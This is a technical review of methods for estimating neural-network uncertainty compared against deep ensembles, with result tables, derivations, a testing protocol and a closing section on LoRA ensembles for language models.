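In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026), Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues tested whether BatchEnsemble's members differ enough to provide an ensemble's uncertainty. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images and on the most severely corrupted ones, and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar SVHN images. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence on SVHN, a measure of disagreement between members.

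| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | AUROC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble was indistinguishable from a single network on all three quality measures, given the variation between seeds. Its members hardly disagreed, even on images of house numbers. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, four members had almost identical weights and predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg think this happens because the training signal for the shared matrix overwhelms the small differences between the members.

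Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings available to separate networks. Because this is true of any method that shares weights, it doesn't show that the members must agree, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

They attribute the conflict with the original results largely to scale, since Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 here. Other tests give this some support. In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022), BatchEnsemble lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.1% to 71.2% with ResNet-18 and from 78.3% to 66.6% with ResNet-50, but raised it from 80.3% to 82.3% with a Wide ResNet. In their own test, Wen and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members disagreed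 about as much as separately trained networks when training data were limited.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on other kinds of data in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. They compared ten-member ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series, and found that BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles. For California house prices, they held out districts with extreme values of two important features. With prices scaled from 0 to 1, the typical error rose to about 0.18 for both kinds of ensemble but to 0.54 for a single network and for MC dropout.

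On the same shifted data, the epistemic part of the variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. An error of 0.18 corresponds to a variance of only 0.03, so the deep ensemble's larger figure is not better here. On several of the other datasets, every method tied with the single network, so those tests give little evidence about which is best. The networks were also tiny, with hidden layers of 32 units. At that width, BatchEnsemble needed 65% more weights than a single network to predict incomes from census data, for a total of 7,584.

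Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers may make it hard for the members to become different, because these layers already reuse the same weights across the image. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the result on MNIST, where the network had no convolutional layers.

### Several small networks inside one

The multi-input multi-output method (MIMO) of Havasi and colleagues trains several ensemble members inside one ordinary network. For example, the first layer might take three images at once and the last layer make three predictions. During training the three images are unrelated, and each output is trained to label only its own image. Information about the other two images doesn't help, so training splits the network into three nearly separate parts. To classify a new image, MIMO uses it as all three inputs and averages the predictions. The extra inputs and outputs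 add only 0.03% to the number of weights.

Havasi and colleagues checked whether the members were separate by changing one input at a time. Almost every internal unit responded to only one of the inputs, and the members disagreed about as much as independently trained networks. The network's capacity limits how many members it can fit. Performance peaked at two to four members on CIFAR, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet lacked the capacity for even two independent members. On ImageNet, Havasi and colleagues gave both members the same image 60% of the time so that the members could share some features.

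The table gives their results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, including an ensemble of four networks with half the usual number of filters. Halving the filters leaves about a quarter of the weights, so these four networks together are about as large as one full-width network.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.8% | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.63 ms |
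| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 81.5% | 0.056 | 0.191 | 2.55 ms |
| MIMO, 3 members | 82.0% | 0.022 | 0.129 | 0.64 ms |
| Four half-width networks | 81.5% | 0.017 | 0.111 | 0.82 ms |
| Four full-width networks | 82.7% | 0.021 | 0.138 | 2.54 ms |

MIMO predicts as fast as one network, but training it took about as much compute as training an ensemble, because each batch contained every image four times and training ran for longer.

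In the tests by Laurent and colleagues, MIMO did worse than a single Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 0.034 against 0.029. However, they list the setting $\rho = 1$, which in the original MIMO paper means that the inputs are always the same image. This removes the reason for the members to differ. If both papers use the symbol in the same way, this was not a fair test of MIMO.

The half-width networks had the lowest ECE in the table, using nothing more than the ordinary ensemble procedure. Packed-Ensembles, the method of Laurent and colleagues, builds on the same idea and runs all the small networks together as separate groups of channels inside one large network. If $\alpha$ is a widening factor and $M$ the number of members, each member has $\alpha/M$ times the usual width. A layer of the whole ensemble then has

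$$M \left(\frac{\alpha}{M}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{M}$$

times as many weights as the same layer in one ordinary network. With four members and $\alpha = 2$, a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 becomes four layers of 500 by 500, which again have 1,000,000 weights. Splitting each member's channels into two further groups halves that number.

With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Packed-Ensembles reached 81.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.020, compared with 80.9% and 0.026 for a deep ensemble with six times as many weights. Dividing the smaller ResNet-18 worked less well. Its packed version was 76.4% accurate, compared with 78.2% for a deep ensemble. On ImageNet, a packed ResNet-50 was hardly more accurate than a single network (77.9% against 77.8%), while a deep ensemble reached 79.2%. So small members work well only when the original network has spare capacity.

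### Members from a single training run

Snapshot ensembles are made of copies of one network saved during training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, repeatedly falls and then jumps back up. The network settles into a solution as the rate falls, the program saves a copy, and the jump moves the weights away from that solution. Training ten copies this way takes about as much computation as training one network, but each copy still needs its own pass at prediction time. Wen and colleagues point out that the method is incompatible with transformers, the design behind most language models, because they need a different learning-rate schedule.

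Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) fits a Gaussian to the network's weights from the last phase of training and samples ensemble members from it, much like the Gaussian sampling that Fort and colleagues tested. Even the simplest version, which fits a separate Gaussian to each weight, doubles the memory needed to store the weights.

According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SWAG is well calibrated on familiar data but has limited ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. SWAG usually stays in one valley of the loss, where networks tend to make similar predictions.

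### Measuring the distance from the training data

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between classes, so it can be nearly certain about something unlike any training example. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, argue that confidence should depend on the distance from the training data instead. If nothing is known about unfamiliar inputs, the prediction with the lowest worst-case expected log loss or Brier score is a weighted average of the model's prediction and equal probabilities for all labels. The weight on the model's prediction is the chance that the input is familiar. If a ten-class network gives "cat" 90% and the image has an 80% chance of being familiar, the best probability for "cat" is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.

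Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), makes two changes to an ordinary network. The first replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. This layer turns the network's features into a list $\Phi$ of 1,024 random cosine functions, and training fits one weight to each. After training, the program computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for these weights. For a yes-or-no classifier,

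$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Phi_i \Phi_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training examples, $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $\tau$ is a constant. The variance of the raw score for a new input is $\Phi^\top \Sigma\, \Phi$. It is small if the input's features resemble those of many training examples and large if they resemble none. The network then shrinks its raw scores according to this variance, much like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for every input.

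The other change, spectral normalization, limits how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs. Without it, the network could give very different images nearly the same features, and the output layer could not distinguish them. Many modern networks consist of blocks that add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most half the distance between those inputs, a block multiplies that distance by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

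This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten such blocks, the factor can be anywhere from 0.001 to 58. Liu and colleagues also relax the limit in practice, because a strict limit would make the network less accurate. The evidence for SNGP is therefore experimental. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Network | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
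|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| New output layer only | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the output layer. Spectral normalization mattered in a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, where only the full method became uncertain everywhere far from the data. A deep ensemble of ten networks stayed confident there, except near the boundary between the classes.

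SNGP did not improve accuracy, scoring 95.7% against the ordinary network's 95.8%. Ensembles usually do improve accuracy, so SNGP provides only part of their benefit. Liu and colleagues recommend combining the two where possible, and an ensemble of SNGP networks did best in their tests. According to the method's first paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), computing the variance adds only a small overhead to each prediction.

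Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax output layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and sums the densities, weighted by how common each class is. A new image with a low total density is unfamiliar, which signals epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high but the softmax probabilities are spread out, the image is familiar but ambiguous.

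Liu and colleagues object that such methods are too computationally demanding when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, a separate covariance matrix for each class would mean storing about 4 billion entries in total. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the reliability of single-network estimates like these depends on the network's design and training.

### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

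A network without members of its own can also learn to describe the spread of an ensemble's predictions. It outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible list of class probabilities and has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each label. The average probability of label $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. A larger $\alpha_0$ means less spread.

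With three labels, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each label an average probability of one third. The first set makes every list of probabilities equally likely, which represents ignorance. The second concentrates on lists close to one third each, like the predictions of an ensemble whose members agree that an image is ambiguous.

Prior networks learn this difference from examples. The target might be (101, 1, 1) for a familiar image of the first class, and it is (1, 1, 1) for images from a separate, unfamiliar set. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales traced a fault in the original method to the direction of the KL divergence used as the loss. If similar images are sometimes labeled "dog" and sometimes "wolf", the original loss makes the network spread out its prediction to cover both targets, so an ambiguous image looks unfamiliar.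 Reversing the divergence trains the network toward the average of the target parameters, which is (71, 31, 1) if 70% of the labels are "dog" and 30% are "wolf".

The parameters in this example add up to 103, as they do for every familiar image. The designer chooses this total, so it would be the same after ten training images or ten million. A prior network can therefore learn to separate familiar images from the kind of unfamiliar images it saw in training, but its output does not show how much it has learned from the training data.

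Evidential networks usually train without unfamiliar images. They interpret each parameter as 1 plus the amount of evidence for a label, and a low total as epistemic uncertainty. One common loss averages the Brier score over the Dirichlet distribution. If $m_k$ is the average probability of label $k$ and $Y_k$ is the outcome coded as 0 or 1, this loss equals

$$\sum_k (m_k - Y_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}.$$

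The second sum shrinks as $\alpha_0$ grows, whatever the outcome. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the network's evidence estimate up without limit, even if the network has seen few examples. An added penalty stops this, but then the penalty's strength determines the reported uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to this penalty among the method's known weaknesses, along with overconfidence on inputs far from the training data.

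### Why outcomes alone cannot teach epistemic uncertainty

Choosing a better loss would not solve this problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in 2023 that no scoring rule of the usual kind, which compares a prediction with the observed outcome, can train a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty accurately.

A short argument shows the difficulty. Suppose the network reports a distribution $Q$ over lists of probabilities, while the true list is itself a random draw from $Q^*$. If $\bar{q}_k$ is the average probability of label $k$ under $Q^*$, the expected loss is

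$$\sum_k \bar{q}_k\, \ell(Q, k).$$

This formula depends on $Q^*$ only through its average. Suppose one $Q^*$ always gives a 50% chance of rain, and another gives 99% half of the time and 1% otherwise. Both average 50%, so any given report has the same expected loss in both cases. If a scoring rule made the truth the only best report in one case, the same report would also be best in the other, where it is false. Proper scoring rules for ordinary predictions avoid this problem because such predictions only have to get the average right.

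The obstacle disappears if training supplies more than one outcome per input. Two independent labels for the same case would agree half of the time if the chance were always 50%, but 98% of the time if it were 99% or 1%. Few datasets have such repeated labels. Malinin and Gales note that training a network to predict a Dirichlet is straightforward if it can learn from several probability lists for each input. An ensemble can provide those lists. A defender of evidential networks could reply that a user who only wants to flag unusual inputs needs a useful ranking rather than an accurate amount of uncertainty. That is reasonable, but the ranking must then be tested, because the loss does not ensure that it is right.

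### Distilling an ensemble

Distillation trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the average prediction of a trained ensemble. The student can give good probabilities in one pass, but it loses the information about how much the ensemble's members disagree.

Ensemble distribution distillation keeps this information by having the student output a Dirichlet distribution. Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, describe its loss as the average negative log-likelihood of the members' predictions:

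$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log \text{Dir}(p_m; \alpha).$$

The student is trained on several probability lists for each input, so the theorem of Bengs and colleagues does not rule out this approach. But the student can learn only the disagreement the ensemble shows on the distillation images. Large networks often fit their training images almost perfectly, so the members all make confident predictions on those images and leave little disagreement to copy. The method also requires training the whole ensemble first, so it saves computation only at prediction time.

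Fathullah and Gales avoid the separate ensemble by using one network as both teacher and student. During training, they multiply the features before the last layer by random noise several times to get several predictions, and train the same network to output a Dirichlet distribution that describes them. The extra computation is a few passes through the last layer. On CIFAR-100, the resulting networks did better than ordinary ones and MC dropout. However, the noise affects only the last layer, so it can't reproduce the differences between networks that have learned different features.

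### Costs and measured quality

The table compares resource use and results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with one ordinary network's resource use set to 1. Each arrow goes from a single network's result to the method's result in the same test, because the single networks differed between tests. An asterisk marks figures from the method's own authors. Resource use for prediction is measured time, except for Packed-Ensembles, where it is the number of multiplications and additions. The half-width ensemble has the best support among the low-resource options in this table, because researchers promoting a different method reported its low ECE.

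| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.023 → 0.010 | – | Havasi and colleagues |
| Deep ensemble of 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.029 → 0.013 | 0.932 → 0.960 | Laurent and colleagues |
| BatchEnsemble of 4 | 1.5 or more | 4.0 | 0.023 → 0.021 | – | Havasi and colleagues |
| BatchEnsemble of 4 | 1.5 or more | 4.0 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.932 → 0.925 | Laurent and colleagues |
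| Four half-width networks | about 1 | 1.3 | 0.023 → 0.008 | – | Havasi and colleagues |
| MIMO, 3 members | about 4 | 1.0 | 0.023 → 0.010* | – | Havasi and colleagues |
| Packed-Ensembles of 4 | about 1 | 0.7 | 0.029 → 0.009* | 0.932 → 0.965* | Laurent and colleagues |
| SNGP | about 1 | just over 1 | 0.028 → 0.017* | 0.946 → 0.960* | Liu and colleagues |
| Snapshots or SWAG | about 1 | 1 per member | – | – | – |
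| Prior network | about 1, plus unfamiliar images | 1 | – | – | – |
| Student of 4 networks | about 5 | 1 | – | – | – |

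## What makes a comparison with deep ensembles fair?

A new method can seem to match a deep ensemble because its developers corrected its confidence, gave it more computation or tuned it more carefully. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, showed how much the confidence correction matters. They compared deep ensembles with seven other ways of averaging predictions, using test images like those in the training data. They trained more than 1,000 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 50 for ImageNet.

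### Correcting every method's confidence

Suppose one yes-or-no classifier is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident, and another is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident. Their log losses are 0.470 and 0.423, so the less accurate one scores better. Temperature scaling would lower the first one's confidence to 90% and its loss to 0.325, which reverses the ranking.

Ashukha and colleagues compare log losses only after fitting a temperature for every method. CIFAR has no separate validation set, so they split the test images in half, fit the temperature on one half and compute the loss on the other, then swap the halves. They average the results over five random splits.

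On CIFAR-10, several Bayesian methods had a lower log loss than a single ordinary network before scaling. After scaling, the ordinary network nearly matched them on three of the four designs. For a Wide ResNet, its loss was 0.125, compared with 0.127 for a Bayesian network with Gaussian weights, 0.122 for a Laplace approximation, 0.119 for MC dropout and 0.095 for an ensemble of ten networks. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles ranked first for two designs only after scaling.

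Scaling also changed the measured effect of test-time augmentation, in which each member is given a different random crop of the image. On ImageNet, augmentation worsened the log loss of deep ensembles before scaling, but after scaling it improved the loss of an ensemble of 50 networks from 0.788 to 0.739. With only five networks, augmentation still worsened the loss after scaling, from 0.823 to 0.855.

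A comparison after temperature scaling suits users who have labelled data to fit the temperature. Other users will get the raw probabilities, so both results are worth reporting. The scaled log loss had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy, so it ranks methods largely by how often they are right.

### How many networks is a method worth?

A difference of 0.01 in log loss is hard to interpret, so Ashukha and colleagues convert it into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method that averages $k$ predictions is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

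$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\{\, l \ge 1 : L_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \le L_{\text{method}}(k) \,\},$$

where $L$ is the average log loss after temperature scaling. They interpolate between whole numbers of networks. On ImageNet, for example, a snapshot ensemble with 50 saved copies had a loss of 0.830, slightly worse than the 0.823 of five separate networks, so its equivalent is 4.2.

The table gives the equivalents for 100 averaged predictions from a Wide ResNet on CIFAR and 50 from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Cyclical SGLD resembles snapshot ensembling but adds noise to the weight updates. Fast geometric ensembling saves copies after short cycles late in training.

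| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 100.0 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 4.1 | 18.8 | – |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 3.2 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 3.3 | 6.0 | – |
| Bayesian network, Gaussian weights | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| MC dropout | 1.4 | 1.5 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The last three methods, which all start from one solution, never performed better than an ensemble of two or three separately trained networks in these experiments. The figure of 100 for snapshots on CIFAR-10 is less convincing. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that they trained the separate networks too briefly, which would make the baseline too weak.

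High equivalents also rest on very small differences in loss. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, show why. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance, across training runs, of the probability that a network gives to the correct label. Expanding the logarithm around $\mu$ gives the expected log loss of $n$ averaged networks:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log \bar{p}] \approx -\log \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 n}.$$

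The first-order term of the expansion averages to zero, and the second-order term contributes the variance of the average, $\sigma^2/n$, divided by $2\mu^2$. The gains from adding networks therefore shrink as they do for the Brier score. On ImageNet, going from 10 networks to 50 lowered the negative log-likelihood only from 0.805 to 0.788.

### Equal in computation, memory or time?

The deep ensemble equivalent compares methods by the number of predictions they average. Comparing them by another measure, such as the computation needed for training or prediction, can favour other methods. On CIFAR, methods that save copies of the network during one training run typically matched deep ensembles with two to five times fewer passes through the training data, but they needed up to 25 times as much computation for each prediction.

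Comparing methods by their number of networks can also overstate an ensemble's training time. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) measured training times for models of the forces between atoms. On the larger dataset, five ordinary networks took 1.3 hours in total, while two kinds of Bayesian neural network took 1.2 and 0.9 hours. The ensemble's clearest speed advantage was in making predictions.

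Lobacheva and colleagues fixed the total number of weights instead. They compared one wide network with several narrower ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout separately for each width. For a wide range of totals, several medium-sized networks had lower scaled log loss and higher accuracy than one large network. A single network might still match them, but it would need more weights.

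An ensemble took more time than a single network that used the same memory. With four times the weights of a standard VGG network, testing took 111 seconds for one wide network and 132 seconds for four standard networks run in turn. A pass through the training data took 42 seconds for the wide network and 64 seconds for the four standard ones. The best number of networks depends on the budget, but Lobacheva and colleagues could usually predict it, or come within one step of it, by training six networks of each size and extrapolating from ensembles of one to four.

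A comparison at equal running time can still be unfair to a deep ensemble if the ensemble's time is used badly. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compared an ensemble of 125 ordinary networks with a ten-member Bayesian deep ensemble, which samples from the posterior and took about as long to run. On a small tabular dataset, the Bayesian ensemble's typical error was about half as large (0.14 against 0.29), and its likelihood was also much better. But averaging can't remove an error that all 125 networks share, and larger networks or longer training might have been a better use of the same time. The result shows that adding members was a poor use of time in this experiment, but it doesn't show that every ordinary ensemble would do worse.

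### Tuning the ensemble as an ensemble

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) calls deep ensembles "hyperparameter-free", meaning they have no settings to tune. That is true of the averaging, but the members still need a learning rate, weight decay and a stopping point. Developers usually choose these for a single network and reuse them for the ensemble.

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* tested whether this puts the ensemble at a disadvantage. For three of four tasks, the weight decay that minimized the ensemble's log loss was lower than the best one for a single network. Slight overfitting does less harm in an ensemble because averaging cancels part of it. The lower setting reduced the error of an ensemble that classified molecules from 19.2% to 18.5%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of one trained on CIFAR-10 from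 0.009 to 0.006. On a tabular dataset, it reduced the error slightly but raised the ECE from 0.001 to 0.004.

The stopping point made a more consistent difference. Stopping all members when the ensemble's loss stopped improving gave lower error and log loss than stopping each member at its own best point. Stopping them together requires almost no extra computation if the members train in parallel, whereas tuning weight decay for the ensemble requires training an ensemble for every candidate value.

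*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) tuned its ensemble thoroughly. The search included ensembles of 5, 50 and 100 networks, four designs, and several learning rates, training lengths and weight penalties. The paper's new Bayesian method performed about as well as the tuned ensemble.

### Repeated runs and shifted data

The same comparison shows why one needs several training runs. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, the ensemble had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than the Bayesian method, 1.481 against 1.510. But the Bayesian method's score had a spread of 0.43 over five trials, so a difference of 0.03 doesn't show that the ensemble is better. Chance can matter even more for unfamiliar inputs, as Fang and colleagues found with equally accurate ImageNet networks.

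Repeating an experiment with ensembles takes many networks, but drawing them from a common pool makes this easier. Lobacheva and colleagues trained many networks of each size and divided them into separate ensembles. A pool of 25 networks, for example, gives five independent ensembles of five to evaluate.

Tests on clean data alone can mislead, as the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues showed for temperature scaling. A fair test on shifted data uses the temperature fitted on clean data.

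### A shared code base

Differences in code and data preparation can affect results as much as the methods do. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with a public library of 83 experiments covering 19 methods on nine benchmarks of images, text and tabular data. Each experiment is a complete program that other researchers can copy and modify. Each benchmark has at least five metrics, and the results come from several random starts. The library also supplies trained networks. For ImageNet, the evaluation covers ordinary, corrupted, newly collected and especially difficult photographs.

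Shared code does not guarantee equal tuning. For a benchmark on diabetic eye disease, Nado and colleagues ran two rounds of 50 trials to choose the settings and published the results so that others could retune their own methods. But for CIFAR and ImageNet, they refer to each method's original paper for the tuning details, so some methods may have been tuned more thoroughly than others.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a newer framework, reports computation alongside accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. On Adiac, a time-series dataset, a deep ensemble and Packed-Ensembles each did better on some measures. The deep ensemble was more accurate (78.3% against 75.8%) and had a lower ECE (6.7 points against 9.9). Packed-Ensembles had a lower false-positive rate when detecting unfamiliar inputs (36% against 41%) and used a quarter of the computation.

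The choice of baselines can matter more than their number. Ray and Srivastava compared their method, VOLTA, with ten others and reported an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, against 0.044 to 0.102 for the rest. VOLTA includes temperature scaling, and none of the ten other methods they list is a deep ensemble. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether VOLTA could replace a deep ensemble.

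### Cross-validation ensembles are something else

Researchers sometimes mislabel a cross-validation ensemble as a deep ensemble in their comparisons. nnU-Net, a popular program for outlining organs and tumours in medical images, divides the training data into five parts and trains five networks, each on four of the parts. This is cross-validation, which is meant to estimate accuracy on the part left out, but many researchers then reuse the five networks as an ensemble. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) checked ten studies that claimed to use deep ensembles for this kind of task and found that seven had used cross-validation.

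They compared the two kinds of ensemble on three datasets in which several experts had outlined each image. All five members of the deep ensemble trained on the full training set. The table gives scores multiplied by 100, with arrows from the cross-validation ensemble to the deep ensemble. Overlap compares the ensemble's outline with the experts' consensus. Referral risk is the average error on the remaining cases as a hospital passes the most uncertain ones to a doctor.

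| Measure | MRI scans | CT scans | Eye photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (higher is better) | 84.6 → 85.2 | 93.5 → 93.6 | 93.1 → 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 → 16.7 | 19.6 → 18.3 | 19.9 → 17.9 |
| Referral risk (lower is better) | 9.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 4.4 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| Match with expert disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 → 54.5 | 50.3 → 49.2 | 73.7 → 72.9 |

The deep ensembles and cross-validation ensembles were almost equally accurate, but the deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets. They were also slightly better at flagging failures, though none of those differences was statistically significant. On the CT scans and eye photographs, the cross-validation ensembles' uncertainty matched the experts' disagreement better. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that training on different subsets of the data partly imitates the differences between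 annotators.

The advantage in flagging failures did not hold for every kind of shift. For eye photographs from a clinic absent from training, the deep ensemble's referral risk was 4.3 points worse, although the confidence interval for the difference just included zero. The intervals also account only for the choice of test cases, not for variation between training runs. Each deep-ensemble member saw 25% more data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving members different data. Training five networks on the same 80% of the data would separate that effect from the effect of the amount of data.

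### Choosing the metric by the decision

Some metrics, such as the AUROC for separating a model's correct predictions from its errors, are unsuitable for comparing models. A classifier that is wrong on half of its images gets a perfect 1 if it is always less confident in its errors than in its correct predictions. Another that makes one error in 100 images gets only 0.90 if it is more confident in that error than in ten of its correct predictions. Ashukha and colleagues point out that each model makes different errors, so the scores measure performance on different tasks. They prefer to plot accuracy against the share of predictions rejected, which also avoids the dependence on calibration in the confidence-threshold plots of 2017.

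Proper scores avoid this problem but can still rank models differently. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 2% chance of a disease and the other half a 50% chance. Model A predicts 0.1% and 50%, and model B predicts 2% and 60%. Compared with predicting the true probabilities, A adds 0.0002 to the expected squared error and B adds 0.0050, so A scores better. In expected log loss, A adds 0.021 and B adds 0.010, so B scores better.

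Which model is more useful depends on the treatment threshold. A threshold of 1% suits a disease that is far worse to miss than to treat needlessly. At that threshold, model A would wrongly leave the low-risk group untreated, so model B is better. If unnecessary treatment is slightly worse than a missed case, the threshold might be 55%. Model B would then wrongly treat the high-risk group, so model A is better.

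The same conflict can occur in real comparisons. In the tests against the tuned ensemble, the Bayesian method had the better CRPS for predicting the age of abalone (1.372 against 1.498), but the ensemble had the better negative log-likelihood (2.036 against 2.260). For car fuel consumption, the ensemble had the better CRPS and the Bayesian method had the better negative log-likelihood. These reversals are uncertain because results varied between trials.

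Schneider and colleagues therefore average the cost of decisions over the possible thresholds $c$, with weights $\pi(c)$ chosen to suit the application:

$$\text{metric} = \int \text{cost}(c)\, \pi(c)\, dc.$$

The ECE can't be written this way, because the effect of changing one prediction depends on the others in its bin, whereas the costs of treating different patients add up. The same construction works for other decisions, such as whether to accept a numerical forecast or pay an expert a fixed price $\lambda$ to make it. For that decision, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood corresponds to weighting prices in proportion to $1/\lambda^2$, so a price of 1 counts 100 times as much as a price of 10.

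One test ranked models for a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead, both by each metric and by the money earned. The median rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical, was −0.16 for negative log-likelihood, −0.24 for ECE and 0.16 for each of two new metrics. The new metrics did better, but a correlation of 0.16 means that a metric orders only about 58% of pairs of models correctly, and the correlation was negative on some test sets. A metric designed for a general type of decision is still a weak substitute for calculating the actual costs when they are known.

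### A protocol for testing against five networks

1. Before training, write down the decision that the uncertainty estimate will serve and choose the main metric to fit it. Add log loss or the Brier score so that others can compare results.
2. Set aside a test set, at least one naturally shifted test set and a small validation set. In the tuning study, 1–5% of the data was usually enough for validation. Train every ensemble member on all the remaining data.
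3. Include a single network and a five-member ensemble. Add an ensemble that matches the new method's memory or computation, for example five narrower networks, and report training time, prediction time and the number of weights for all of them.
4. Give each method the same number of tuning trials. Choose the ensemble's temperature and stopping point by the loss of its averaged prediction.
5. Train 25 networks and divide them into five separate ensembles. Train the new method five times as well.
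6. Report results before and after temperature scaling, and keep the fitted temperature unchanged on shifted data.
7. Measure the loss of ensembles of one to five networks and use it to calculate the new method's deep ensemble equivalent. If the method beats all five, report it as "more than five" or train more networks.
8. Give the difference between the methods with its variation across training runs and across test cases. If the new method wins only on one metric or only on clean data, say so next to the main result.

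## Do the methods carry over to large language models?

Testing a method against deep ensembles requires training at least five networks, and nobody pretrains a frontier language model five times to estimate its uncertainty. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even storing several copies of a large model is difficult. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) reports that one copy of LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion weights, takes 25 GB on disk and about six seconds to load onto a graphics processor.

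The members of a language-model ensemble usually share one pretrained network and differ only in their fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task. They therefore lack the separate random starting weights that make the members of an ordinary deep ensemble differ.

### Ensembles of small add-ons

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes such ensembles affordable. It freezes the pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, called an adapter, for each member:

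$$W_m = W + \alpha B_m A_m,$$

where $B_m$ has only $r$ columns, $A_m$ has only $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a constant. A layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs has 25 million weights, but its adapter has only 80,000 if $r = 8$. Training starts with $B_m$ at zero and $A_m$ at random values, so every member begins as an exact copy of the pretrained model. An adapter for LLaMA-13B takes 30 MB and loads in a tenth of a second. The saving is in memory, since each member still needs its own pass through the large model.

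Wang and colleagues trained five adapters on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter, while MC dropout helped only slightly. On common-sense questions, the ensemble was 83% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06.

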